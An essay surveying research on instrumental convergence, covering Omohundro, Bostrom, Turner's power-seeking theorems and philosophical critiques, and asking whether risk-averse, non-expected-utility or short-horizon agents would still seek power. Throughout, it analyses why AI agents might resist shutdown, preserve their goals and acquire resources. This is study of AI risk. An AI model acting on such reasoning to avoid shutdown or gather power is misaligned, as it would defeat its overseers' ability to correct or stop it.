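# Does instrumental convergence hold for risk-averse, non-expected-utility or short-horizon agents?

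## The original claim and the kind of agent it assumed (2008 to 2016)

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few means, such as survival and resources, serve most final goals, so most capable agents will pursue them whatever they ultimately want. A final goal is one an agent has for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it has because reaching it helps with something else. The claim matters mostly in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), where it supports the worry that a machine with a harmless-looking goal might resist shutdown, or compete with people for energy and money, because existing and having resources help with nearly everything. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes a well-known line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Later writers often group these means together as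 power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

The usual arguments for instrumental convergence assume an agent that assigns every outcome a number, picks the option with the highest expected value, and has a long future to care about. People are not much like this, and AI systems need not be either. An agent might dislike risk, leave some pairs of options unranked, or care about nothing beyond the next step. Whether instrumental convergence still holds for such agents depends on which parts of the original argument rely on the assumptions they violate.

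### Omohundro's drives

The modern claim goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to model and improve themselves. They would clarify their goals, turn them into a utility function (a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is) and guard that function against tampering. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

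Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will try to stop anyone who reaches for its plug, because it can't play chess once unplugged. It will also try to break into other machines and copy itself onto them, because extra machines help it play. It would do both even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving or stealing. Omohundro allowed some exceptions, mainly to goal preservation. For example, an agent in a conflict might add retribution to its own utility function, because opponents who can see the change will then hesitate to harm it.

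The argument depends on expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Omohundro (2013) makes this explicit in *Rational agents have universal drives*, arguing that a system that maximizes expected utility will develop subgoals about resources, because most goals need resources and more resources usually allow better outcomes. Omohundro argues that AI systems would maximize expected utility because any other agent is open to exploitation, and a self-improving system would repair that weakness. Philosophers later contested this claim. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical review of the argument, identifies a key assumption, that AIs will seek to re-express their goals as a utility function. It also objects that Omohundro cites people's appetite for self-improvement as support for the thesis, but doesn't count the many people who lack that appetite as evidence against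 it.

The argument also depends a good deal on how long the system will operate. A system that improves its own algorithms gets, in Omohundro's phrase, "better performance forever". Improving efficiency takes a one-time effort and benefits the system for the rest of its lifetime, and the system can use resources for longer if it acquires them early. If the lifetime is short enough, the one-time effort is no longer worthwhile.

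### Bostrom's thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its name and its standard wording. He called certain instrumental values convergent because attaining them would raise the chance of realizing the agent's goal for a wide range of final goals and situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five values he listed are self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Bostrom thought "drive" was an unhelpful word for these, since people file tax returns for instrumental reasons without feeling any urge to.

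Bostrom attaches conditions to most of these. His argument for self-preservation assumes an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future"; an agent without such a goal would lack this reason to preserve itself. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence. Bostrom is also less concerned about irrationality than Omohundro, noting that an agent that does not expect to meet a "savvy bookie" loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent.

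Most agents stop acquiring resources when more is not worth the effort. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without serious rivals could expand through space with almost no effort, because it would need to build and launch only one self-copying probe, and the copies would continue the expansion. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were worth very little to the agent. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos for computers and defences. Bostrom acknowledges that competition or a lack of the necessary technology could change this conclusion.

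A footnote extends this argument with an example that makes its assumption about the agent easy to see. An expected-utility maximizer whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips can keep recounting them after it has made them, because each count slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. As long as no other action has higher expected utility, it keeps testing and gathering resources for the tests. A modest goal therefore doesn't prevent the agent from acquiring resources when it gives up nothing by doing so. However, the argument requires an agent that pursues even very small increases in probability. An agent that settled for a 99% chance of 32 paperclips would not need those increases.

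### What would help and what agents will do

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom joins with the word "implying". Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving an agent's final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad illustrates the difference with money, which would help with many of Thorstad's own goals. Thorstad still would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

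Inferring the second claim from the first requires a theory of how the agent chooses. Thorstad remarks that many existing arguments assume something like expected-utility maximization. Risk aversion and incomplete preferences affect this inference, because they change what an agent does about a useful resource without making the resource less useful. A short horizon affects the first claim, Goal Realization, itself. If an agent's goal ends with the next step, resources that arrive later don't help it, so Goal Realization fails for those resources.

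### A proof in a small world

Until the mid-2010s these arguments were made in prose. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned them into theorems about a simple model world of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and some actions yield new resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region and can get more resources out of it than it puts in. If doing so does not interfere with its best plan for the other regions, at least one of its best plans extracts resources there (Theorem 1). If those resources make possible a better result elsewhere than any it could reach without them, every best plan extracts them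 (Theorem 2). The same holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there (Theorem 3). In the paper's toy example, the agent burns bits in a region it does not care about to get the energy to set bits to 1 in others. As long as enough bits elsewhere still need setting, it burns all or all but one of the bits in that region. In the model, nothing is random, utility depends only on the final state of the world, and the agent can find the exact best plan. The agent is also outside the world it acts on, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge makes self-preservation awkward to represent.

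Because the model has no chance in it, every plan has a certain result, and a cautious agent will choose the same plans as a bold one if both rank the final states in the same order. Theorems 1 and 2 therefore do not require an expected-utility maximizer, only an agent that can rank all the final states and takes the best it can get. But the model leaves out the situation in which caution might matter, an attempt that uses resources and could fail. It also leaves out impatience, since only the last state counts and the agent loses nothing by waiting.

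### Four ways to describe an agent

To compute the expected utility of an option A, multiply the utility of its outcome in each possible state of the world Sᵢ by the probability of that state, and add up the results:

EU(A) = Σ u(A, Sᵢ) · p(Sᵢ)

An expected-utility maximizer ranks gambles by their average utility and ignores how widely the outcomes are spread. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both average 4.5, so if the amounts are utilities, an expected-utility maximizer is indifferent between them.

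Risk aversion can mean two things. An agent is risk-averse in resources if it values each further unit less than the last. For instance, if its utility is the square root of the amount it has, four units are worth twice as much to it as one. Such an agent turns down some gambles that would give it more of the resource on average, but it still maximizes expected utility.

A rank-dependent agent gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble because they are worse. For a gamble with two outcomes, it starts with the utility of the worse one and adds the difference in utility between the two, multiplied by a weight lower than the probability of the better one (the square of that probability, for example). This violates expected utility theory. Many people seem to choose in roughly this way. In a famous pair of choices that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, most people take a certain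 $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both preferences consistent with maximizing expected utility.

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Slightly improving one option can distinguish this from indifference. If a law firm added $100 to the salary, someone indifferent between careers in law and music would choose law, but someone torn between them would usually still be torn.

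The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. At γ = 0, the agent is myopic and values only the immediate reward.

In another footnote, Bostrom considered an agent that discounts the future exponentially but can expand only at a polynomial rate because of the speed of light. He argued that expansion would not eventually stop being worthwhile for such an agent. The present value of what a probe brings back in 100 million years is tiny, but so is the present cost of launching it then, and the two shrink together up to a constant factor. For impatient agents, that constant determines whether launching is worthwhile at all. If the payoff arrives after d steps and the discount factor is γ, the launch is worthwhile only when the payoff times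 γᵈ exceeds the cost. At γ = 0.9 with a delay of 100 steps, the payoff has to be almost 38,000 times the cost. The footnote therefore establishes that a discounting agent that would expand today would also expand later, but not whether it would expand today.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an agent has T periods. It can work in every period, which yields 1 unit each time and T units in all, or it can spend the first period trying to acquire resources. With probability 0.6 the attempt succeeds and yields 3 units in every later period, 3(T−1) in all. If it fails, the agent ends up with nothing.

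| Agent | Value of working | Value of trying to acquire | Acquires at 60% odds | Acquires if success is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | T | 0.6 × 3(T−1) | from T = 3 | from T = 2 |
| Square-root utility | √T | 0.6 × √(3(T−1)) | from T = 14 | from T = 2 |
| Rank-dependent (squares the probability of the better outcome) | T | 0.36 × 3(T−1) | from T = 14 | from T = 2 |
| Bounded utility, 1−e^(−0.2x) for x units | 1−e^(−0.2T) | 0.6 × (1−e^(−0.6(T−1))) | never | from T = 2 |

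With two periods and 60% odds, none of the agents takes the gamble, since it averages 1.8 units and work gives 2. With three periods the gamble averages 3.6 units and work gives 3, so the risk-neutral agent gambles. The square-root agent and the rank-dependent agent don't gamble until T = 14. They share this threshold only because of the numbers chosen, for which squaring both sides of the square-root agent's comparison gives the rank-dependent agent's. The bounded agent never gambles. Its utility cannot exceed 1, so a 60% chance of any fortune is worth less than 0.6 to it, and five periods of steady work already bring 0.63.

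The two 14s are sensitive to the odds. If the odds fall from 60% to 57%, both agents refuse at every horizon, while the risk-neutral agent still acquires from T = 3. Risk aversion of either kind may therefore delay the pursuit of resources or prevent it, and a small change in the odds can decide which. In every row the agent would be better off with more units, so resources remain useful to all four agents and only their pursuit of them varies.

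When success is certain, the differences between the agents disappear. Any agent that prefers more to less will choose three units over two, including the bounded agent, which prefers 0.45 to 0.33. Much like the paperclip maker with its 32 paperclips, the bounded agent won't gamble for more but will take more when there is no risk. An agent with incomplete preferences has no row in the table because it may have no threshold. Over some range of T, it could lack a preference between the gamble and the work, and its preferences alone would then not determine what it does.

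Guaranteeing success does not remove the effect of impatience in the same way. If the risk-neutral agent has an endless future and a discount factor γ, it tries to acquire at 60% odds only if γ is above about 0.56. Even when success is certain, it does so only if γ is above one third. A myopic agent goes to work in the first period however good the odds are.

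## Turner's power-seeking theorems and their extension to imperfect optimizers (2019 to 2022)

Benson-Tilsen and Soares started from an agent with one particular goal, whereas the computer scientist Alexander Turner, Smith and colleagues compared all the goals an agent might have. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), they proved that in many environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open, and that agents who care enough about the distant future mostly avoid shutdown. They assumed that agents optimize perfectly, but Turner largely removed this assumption in a second paper in 2022.

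### The model and its definition of power

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action moves the agent from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state, which the agent collects for each step it spends there, with later rewards discounted by γ. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward. An agent that follows an optimal policy therefore maximizes expected utility, where utility is the discounted sum of rewards over time.

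To measure the power of a state, Turner and colleagues draw reward functions at random and average how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of s, because the agent is already in s and receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two permanent states has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

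These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore use "most" in a special sense. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, whichever one they start from, it is true under at least as many reassignments as its reverse, so an even split is enough.

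### Which results need a long horizon

In this model, an option is a record of how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits counting for less. State A's options contain a copy of state B's if swapping the names of some states turns every option available from B into one available from A.

| Result | Main condition | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| A state with more options has at least as much power, for most reward functions | Its options contain a copy of the other state's | Every γ |
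| An action that keeps more options open is optimal at least as often, for most reward functions | Its options contain a copy of the other action's, and the agent can't reach the states behind either action by another route | Every γ |
| Optimal agents tend not to end up in any given permanent state, such as shutdown | The agent can reach at least one other permanent state | γ = 1, where only average reward in the long run matters |

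The first two results cover γ = 0, but they allow a tie in that case. In the paper's main example, a myopic agent with independent, identically distributed rewards is equally likely to take the action that keeps more options open and the one that keeps fewer, because it looks only at the next state and each next state has the same chance of a higher reward. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that few environments have the exact symmetries these two results need. The third result applies much more widely, and they use it to argue that agents avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one permanent "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings reachable.

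Turner had accepted the restriction to long horizons by late 2019. In the blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner wrote that "the power-seeking theorem wasn't as suggestive as I thought" and restricted the claim that most agents stay alive in Pac-Man to the limit of farsightedness. The post also explains why agents don't always head for the most powerful state. Suppose college leads to two careers and trade school to a third, and a trade-school graduate can still go to college. Trade school gives more power because it keeps all three careers possible. But if each career is equally likely to be best, going straight to college is optimal two-thirds of the time.

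### A small case

Suppose an agent can shut down, which puts it in a permanent state, or continue to a passage state. It spends one step in the passage state and then settles in one of three other permanent states. After dividing out a common factor, the agent compares

reward of shutdown with (1−γ) × reward of the passage state + γ × best reward among the three endings.

Suppose the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. As γ nears 1, the passage state stops mattering, and shutdown is best only if it has the highest reward of the four permanent states, which happens a quarter of the time. As γ nears 0, only the two possible next states matter, and shutdown is best half the time. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that shutdown is best is 1/2 − γ/4, which is 37.5% at γ = 0.5 and 27.5% at γ = 0.9.

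With uniform rewards, the passage state has power 3/4 and shutdown has power 1/2, whatever the discount factor. A myopic agent that continues therefore gains power, but this gives it no reason to continue, because the benefit comes one step beyond its horizon.

The results that hold at every γ don't cover this choice, because relabeling states can't turn staying in one state forever into spending a step somewhere else first. Their conclusion can also fail here. Suppose the five states other than the start give rewards of 0, −1, −10, −100 and −1,000 per step, in some order. At γ = 0.5, shutdown is best unless its reward is lower than both the passage state's and the best ending's. This makes shutdown best under 66 of the 120 possible orders, a majority. As γ nears 1, the number falls to 30.

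Thorstad overlooks this in describing the theorems. Thorstad derives shutdown avoidance "for any discount rate" in an environment where both alternatives to shutdown begin with a passage state, and sets aside the separate result for γ = 1. This claims more than Turner and colleagues proved, and it would make a short horizon look less useful for preventing shutdown avoidance than it is.

### Thorstad's objections

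Thorstad's main complaint is that the theorems only concern shutdown. Arguments for AI catastrophe require a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit, namely that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent could avoid shutdown in order to drink green tea or save the whales. Turner and colleagues do suggest that agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they call this a conjecture and admit that they don't formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower anyone else. Thorstad adds that, according to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, disempowering humans might even close off options. Thorstad's objection to the argument for catastrophe seems right, but it is much weaker against instrumental convergence, since self-preservation is one of the values on Bostrom's list and a theorem about shutdown is directly relevant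 to it.

Thorstad's Dreamland objection challenges the counting of states. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, entering it is optimal for most reward functions. In the small case above, if nine such states replaced the shutdown state, they would contain the best ending 75% of the time as γ nears 1. Turner and colleagues could accept this conclusion, but then designers could remove the threat by offering agents a Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. The nine states would then count as one and the figure would fall back to 25%, but the original argument also relied on counting states.

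The best reply is probably that states outside Dreamland differ in ways that goals tend to be about, such as where things are and who is alive, whereas few goals depend on the number of sheep counted. This restores the expectation that most agents would stay out of Dreamland, but it relies on a judgement about what agents are likely to care about, which the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary.

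Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can't predict what a particular agent will do from facts about relabeled goals. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even though it would do something else under most relabelings of those values. Thorstad compares this to helping an old lady cross the street. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

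Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that some relabelings may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their results are best read as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal. If shutdown is optimal under very few relabelings, then an agent that accepts shutdown needs a specific explanation, such as training that reliably produced this preference. The old lady is safe because people's upbringing provides such an explanation. Whether AI training also provides one is an empirical question that counting relabelings can't settle. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* adds that prediction is also limited because, in many situations, no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options.

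Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, made an earlier and broader version of the critique, with five challenges that it also applied to Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Two, premise shifting and the durability of the threat, remain as headings in the 2026 paper. The other three were that the models' agents are wise enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't, that the models assume almost nothing about the designers, and that they leave out moral motivation. The 2024 paper also suggested that risk aversion or bounded utilities could make it less attractive for an agent to strip one region to benefit another. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's deterministic model, only bounded utilities could have this effect, and only for regions the agent cares about.

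### Agents that don't optimize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that making agents stop looking for the best option does not by itself remove the tendency to seek power. Its theorem covers any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed relabeling turns every parameter setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. If n relabelings do this, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings make B more likely than A as make A more likely than B.

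Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a Pac-Man game with three possible outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two and survival in four, because swapping death's utility with that of either fruit turns each assignment that makes death best into one that makes survival best. They prove that the same tendency holds for any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, as long as one set of options, B, contains n relabeled copies of another, A, and the relabelings leave the full set of options unchanged. This covers agents that choose better options with higher probability, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and even agents that minimize utility.

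It also covers satisficers, which Turner and Tadepalli define as agents that choose at random among the options whose expected utility meets a threshold. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 both qualify. If death is worth 0, the satisficer always survives. Otherwise it chooses between death and one of the fruits with equal probability. Survival is more likely than death under two of the six assignments and equally likely under the other four. The table gives the chance of survival under each rule.

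| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Minimizer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Random choice | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The averages match because none of these rules favors a particular outcome. Averaged over the assignments, each outcome is chosen a third of the time, and two of the three outcomes require survival. This makes the theorem very general but weakens its connection to Goal Realization. A minimizer survives because most of the outcomes it could reach require Pac-Man to be alive, not because survival helps it achieve something good.

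Rank-dependent agents don't rank gambles by expected utility, so the theorem about expected utility doesn't cover them. However, its proof only requires that an agent's choice probabilities stay the same when outcomes are renamed and their utilities are moved to match. A rank-dependent agent satisfies this, because the weight it gives an outcome depends on how good and how likely the outcome is, not on its name. An agent with incomplete preferences also satisfies it if it picks at random among the options it can't rank, but not if it falls back on a particular default, such as shutting down.

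For short-horizon agents, the same theorem can imply the opposite. Turner and Tadepalli consider the opening of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has five actions, and suppose that it will die unless it moves down. An agent that maximizes only the reward of its first action will choose a fatal action under at least four times as many relabelings as it will choose the safe one. If the agent instead cares about what is on screen 1,000 steps later, it will usually leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside. They regard retargetability over immediate actions as less worrying than over final outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

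### Quantilizers

The computer scientist Jessica Taylor proposed a more cautious alternative to maximizing in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution P, for instance the plans a trusted person might come up with. It ranks the plans by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, measured by their probability under P. It therefore chooses any plan x with probability at most P(x)/q. Multiplying by the cost of each plan and adding up gives a bound for any cost that is never negative:

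expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

If the trusted person would produce a catastrophic plan once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces it at most once in 10,000 times. A maximizer would choose that plan every time if it had the highest expected utility. A smaller q gives better plans on average but weakens the guarantee, which in this example disappears at q = 0.000001.

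Turner and Tadepalli list quantilizers among the agents their results cover, but only those with a uniform base distribution, where every option is equally likely. In the Pac-Man example, the probability of survival under that base is already two thirds, so the bound offers little protection. Suppose instead that the base assigns 98% probability to death and 1% to each fruit. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer survives at most 20% of the time, however the utilities are assigned. A quantilizer with a suitable base distribution can therefore avoid the tendency, and the 2022 paper doesn't show otherwise.

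### What the theorems imply about trained systems

Turner and Tadepalli extend their argument to training. A training method that can produce agents for many different tasks is retargetable through its reward function, and they expect better methods to be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learned to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of reward could send it elsewhere. Stronger methods explore more of the game, and changing the reward changes where their agents go. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that extending this result to real-world power-seeking is speculative. It requires that training gives agents internal goals and that different rewards produce different goals. They also note Turner's argument that reward shapes a network during training without necessarily becoming the network's goal.

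Turner initially disagreed with a critic who argued that studying optimal policies is misguided because they are so unlike real agents. Turner later called not listening to this "a serious error" and described the focus on optimal policies as "misleading as an alignment frame". Turner came to think that the 2021 theorems may be informative about goals an agent represents internally and plans with, but that they reveal little about how training a system on a given reward will affect its behavior. Turner thought the 2022 paper had a better chance of applying to realistic agents.

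Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close part of this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider an agent that faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation, and count only relabelings that leave the rewards it received in training unchanged. This partly answers Thorstad's complaint about arbitrary relabelings, because the remaining goals all fit the training data equally well. They show that a goal that favours shutdown can become one that doesn't when the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. In their model the agent collects the shutdown reward once and the other reward repeatedly, so the argument requires a high enough discount factor.

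## Philosophers test the claim and its expected-utility assumption (2023 to 2025)

Turner's theorems apply to agents that collect rewards in a particular kind of model, and Thorstad objected mostly to what people inferred from the theorems. Three other philosophers tested instrumental convergence using decision theory, the more general study of how an agent should choose given its goals and beliefs. Dmitri Gallow and Nathaniel Sharadin found little support for most of the claim, while Christian Tarsney defended part of it. Gallow and Tarsney both assume that agents maximize expected utility, and some of their results change without that assumption.

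### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its desires. Gallow represents desires by assigning a random number to each complete way the world could turn out, including what the agent does. The numbers are independent, have the same expected value, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. An act counts as convergent if the agent has a better than 1 in n chance of choosing it from n available acts.

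For any two acts, such an agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which each world that was above average is now equally far below it, and vice versa. Swapping one set for the other reverses the agent's preference. So if the only choices are to acquire resources or not, an agent with random desires is no more likely to prefer one than the other.

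With three or more acts, some are more likely than others to be the best. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility averages many independent draws and usually ends up near the middle. If an act's result is certain, its expected utility depends on a single draw, so the act is more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst. Suppose the draws are normally distributed, one act's result is certain, and two other acts are coin tosses between different pairs of worlds. The agent then chooses the act whose result is certain about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. Gallow doubts that this bias toward leaving less to chance favors the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself more intelligent, for example, may find its own future choices harder to predict.

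This bias is not risk aversion, since Gallow's agents maximize expected utility. A rank-dependent agent would have a further bias, which appears even with only two acts. Suppose the values of outcomes are uniformly distributed and the agent chooses between a certain result and a coin toss. An expected-utility maximizer prefers each half the time. An agent that squares the probability of the better outcome prefers the certain result 58% of the time, because it gives extra weight to the worse outcome of the toss. Rank-dependent agents with random desires are therefore more likely to prefer a certain result to a gamble for resources.

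Gallow's second bias is toward preserving desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two randomly drawn values, while changing them gives it only one. It therefore keeps them two times in three when all the values come from the same distribution. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the usual argument for goal preservation. They argue that by abandoning a goal, an agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time it fails to achieve it.

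The third bias is toward keeping later choices open. In Gallow's Take or Wait case, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. A resolute chooser picks a whole plan at the start and keeps to it. With ten prizes and random desires, it waits nine times out of ten, because only one of its ten plans takes the first prize. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. It also waits nine times out of ten, because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. An agent that cares only about today compares today's prize with having no prize today, so with random desires it is equally likely to take or wait.

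Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that keeping choices open is different from staying alive. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so a resolute agent with random desires will probably play, and a sophisticated one has a weaker bias toward playing. But the example treats being safe now and being safe after one round as outcomes with unrelated values. If the agent places the same value on every future in which it survives, extra rounds only add chances to die. It then plays only if it prefers death, which has a probability of one half when its desires are random.

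A commenter on Gallow's 2023 draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that its models left out the point of acquiring technology, which is to put the agent in a better position later. Gallow replied that power-seeking plans are favored by being more numerous but disfavored by being less predictable, and had "no idea which of these biases will win out". The commenter answered that comparing one plan with another is the wrong test. In the commenter's example, a plan to make a million small changes to the world may be as likely to be preferred as a plan to improve technology once and then make 999,999 larger changes, yet almost all of the best plans could still begin with the improvement. The commenter also suggested considering a deterministic world where the number of actions is constant, so that neither of Gallow's biases would apply.

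The commenter was right about what to count, but the answer still depends on how desires vary. Suppose an agent has three steps to change a number that starts at 0. It can move the number up or down by 1 at each step, or spend the first step getting a tool and then move the number up or down by 10 at each of the other two. Without the tool it can finish at −3, −1, 1 or 3, and with the tool at −20, 0 or 20. If the value of each final number is drawn independently, the agent gets the tool only three times in seven. If it wants the number to be as high or as low as possible, it always gets the tool. Other commenters made the related objection that an agent should value similar worlds similarly. This objection seems to identify the main weakness of Gallow's argument, since goals like making paperclips do follow such a pattern.

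### Sharadin on promoting a goal

Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring resources would promote most goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that this depends on what "promote" means. Most obviously, an act promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more probable, but it is hard to say what the act should be compared with. The comparison can't always be with doing nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will get the job only by doing nothing. Doing nothing promotes the applicant's goal, but it can't make getting the job more probable than doing nothing does.

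Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a specific alternative. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only when those are the agent's only options. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous more often, but many goals don't require it. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

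On another account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If an agent wants to count the grains of sand on a beach, acquiring resources doesn't by itself increase the number it has counted. This account leaves out most planning, since buying a train ticket doesn't bring anyone closer to their destination. Sharadin acknowledges that its supporters usually combine it with the probability account, and the combined account again requires a comparison.

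The gum example works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. This is plausible when the agent wants the gum right now, because any extra money would arrive too late. Without the deadline, extra money protects against a lost coin or a price rise, and an expected-utility maximizer with no other goals, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, would want even a tiny increase in its chances. The example is therefore convincing for an agent with a short horizon or one that accepts a good enough chance, but not for the agent Bostrom had in mind. That agent also doesn't need a definition of "promote", because it can choose the option that makes its goal most probable.

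Sharadin has a better reply, based on the difference between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail disastrously, so an agent might do better to aim for moderate resources even if its goal is open-ended, such as calculating digits of pi. The strength of this reply depends on how difficult the pursuit is, how likely it is to fail, and how bad failure would be. It has less force if a very capable agent could acquire resources easily and safely.

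### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney's defense, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a more general definition of power than Turner's. Each of an agent's plans gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for each possible outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. As in Turner's theorems, goals are drawn at random in a way that favors no outcome over another. Tarsney also assumes that no utility function is ruled out in advance and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

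The first result is that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose one position over another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. This is because the agent can still get the best lottery from the smaller set, and for some goals an additional lottery is better.

The second result, interiority, requires every lottery in the smaller set to lie strictly inside the larger set, so that the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. For example, one position might give three outcomes an equal chance, while another lets the agent raise any one of them to 40% and lower the others to 30%. Every expected-utility maximizer that isn't indifferent between the outcomes will choose the second position, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

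Tarsney applies these results to several items on Bostrom's list. A surviving agent can do nothing, which roughly reproduces the result of being dead, so survival offers at least as many lotteries. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, so information doesn't remove any lotteries. Resources may expand the set of available lotteries in every direction, though Tarsney is more tentative about this. Tarsney admits that real choices almost always close off some possibilities, so the two results will rarely apply exactly. They also don't cover an agent whose horizon ends before the outcomes arrive, because Tarsney's agents care about final outcomes however long they take.

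Tarsney then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get an equal chance of the other nine. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives two agents' expected utility in each of these positions and with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty.

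| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome three times as likely | Has absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1 |

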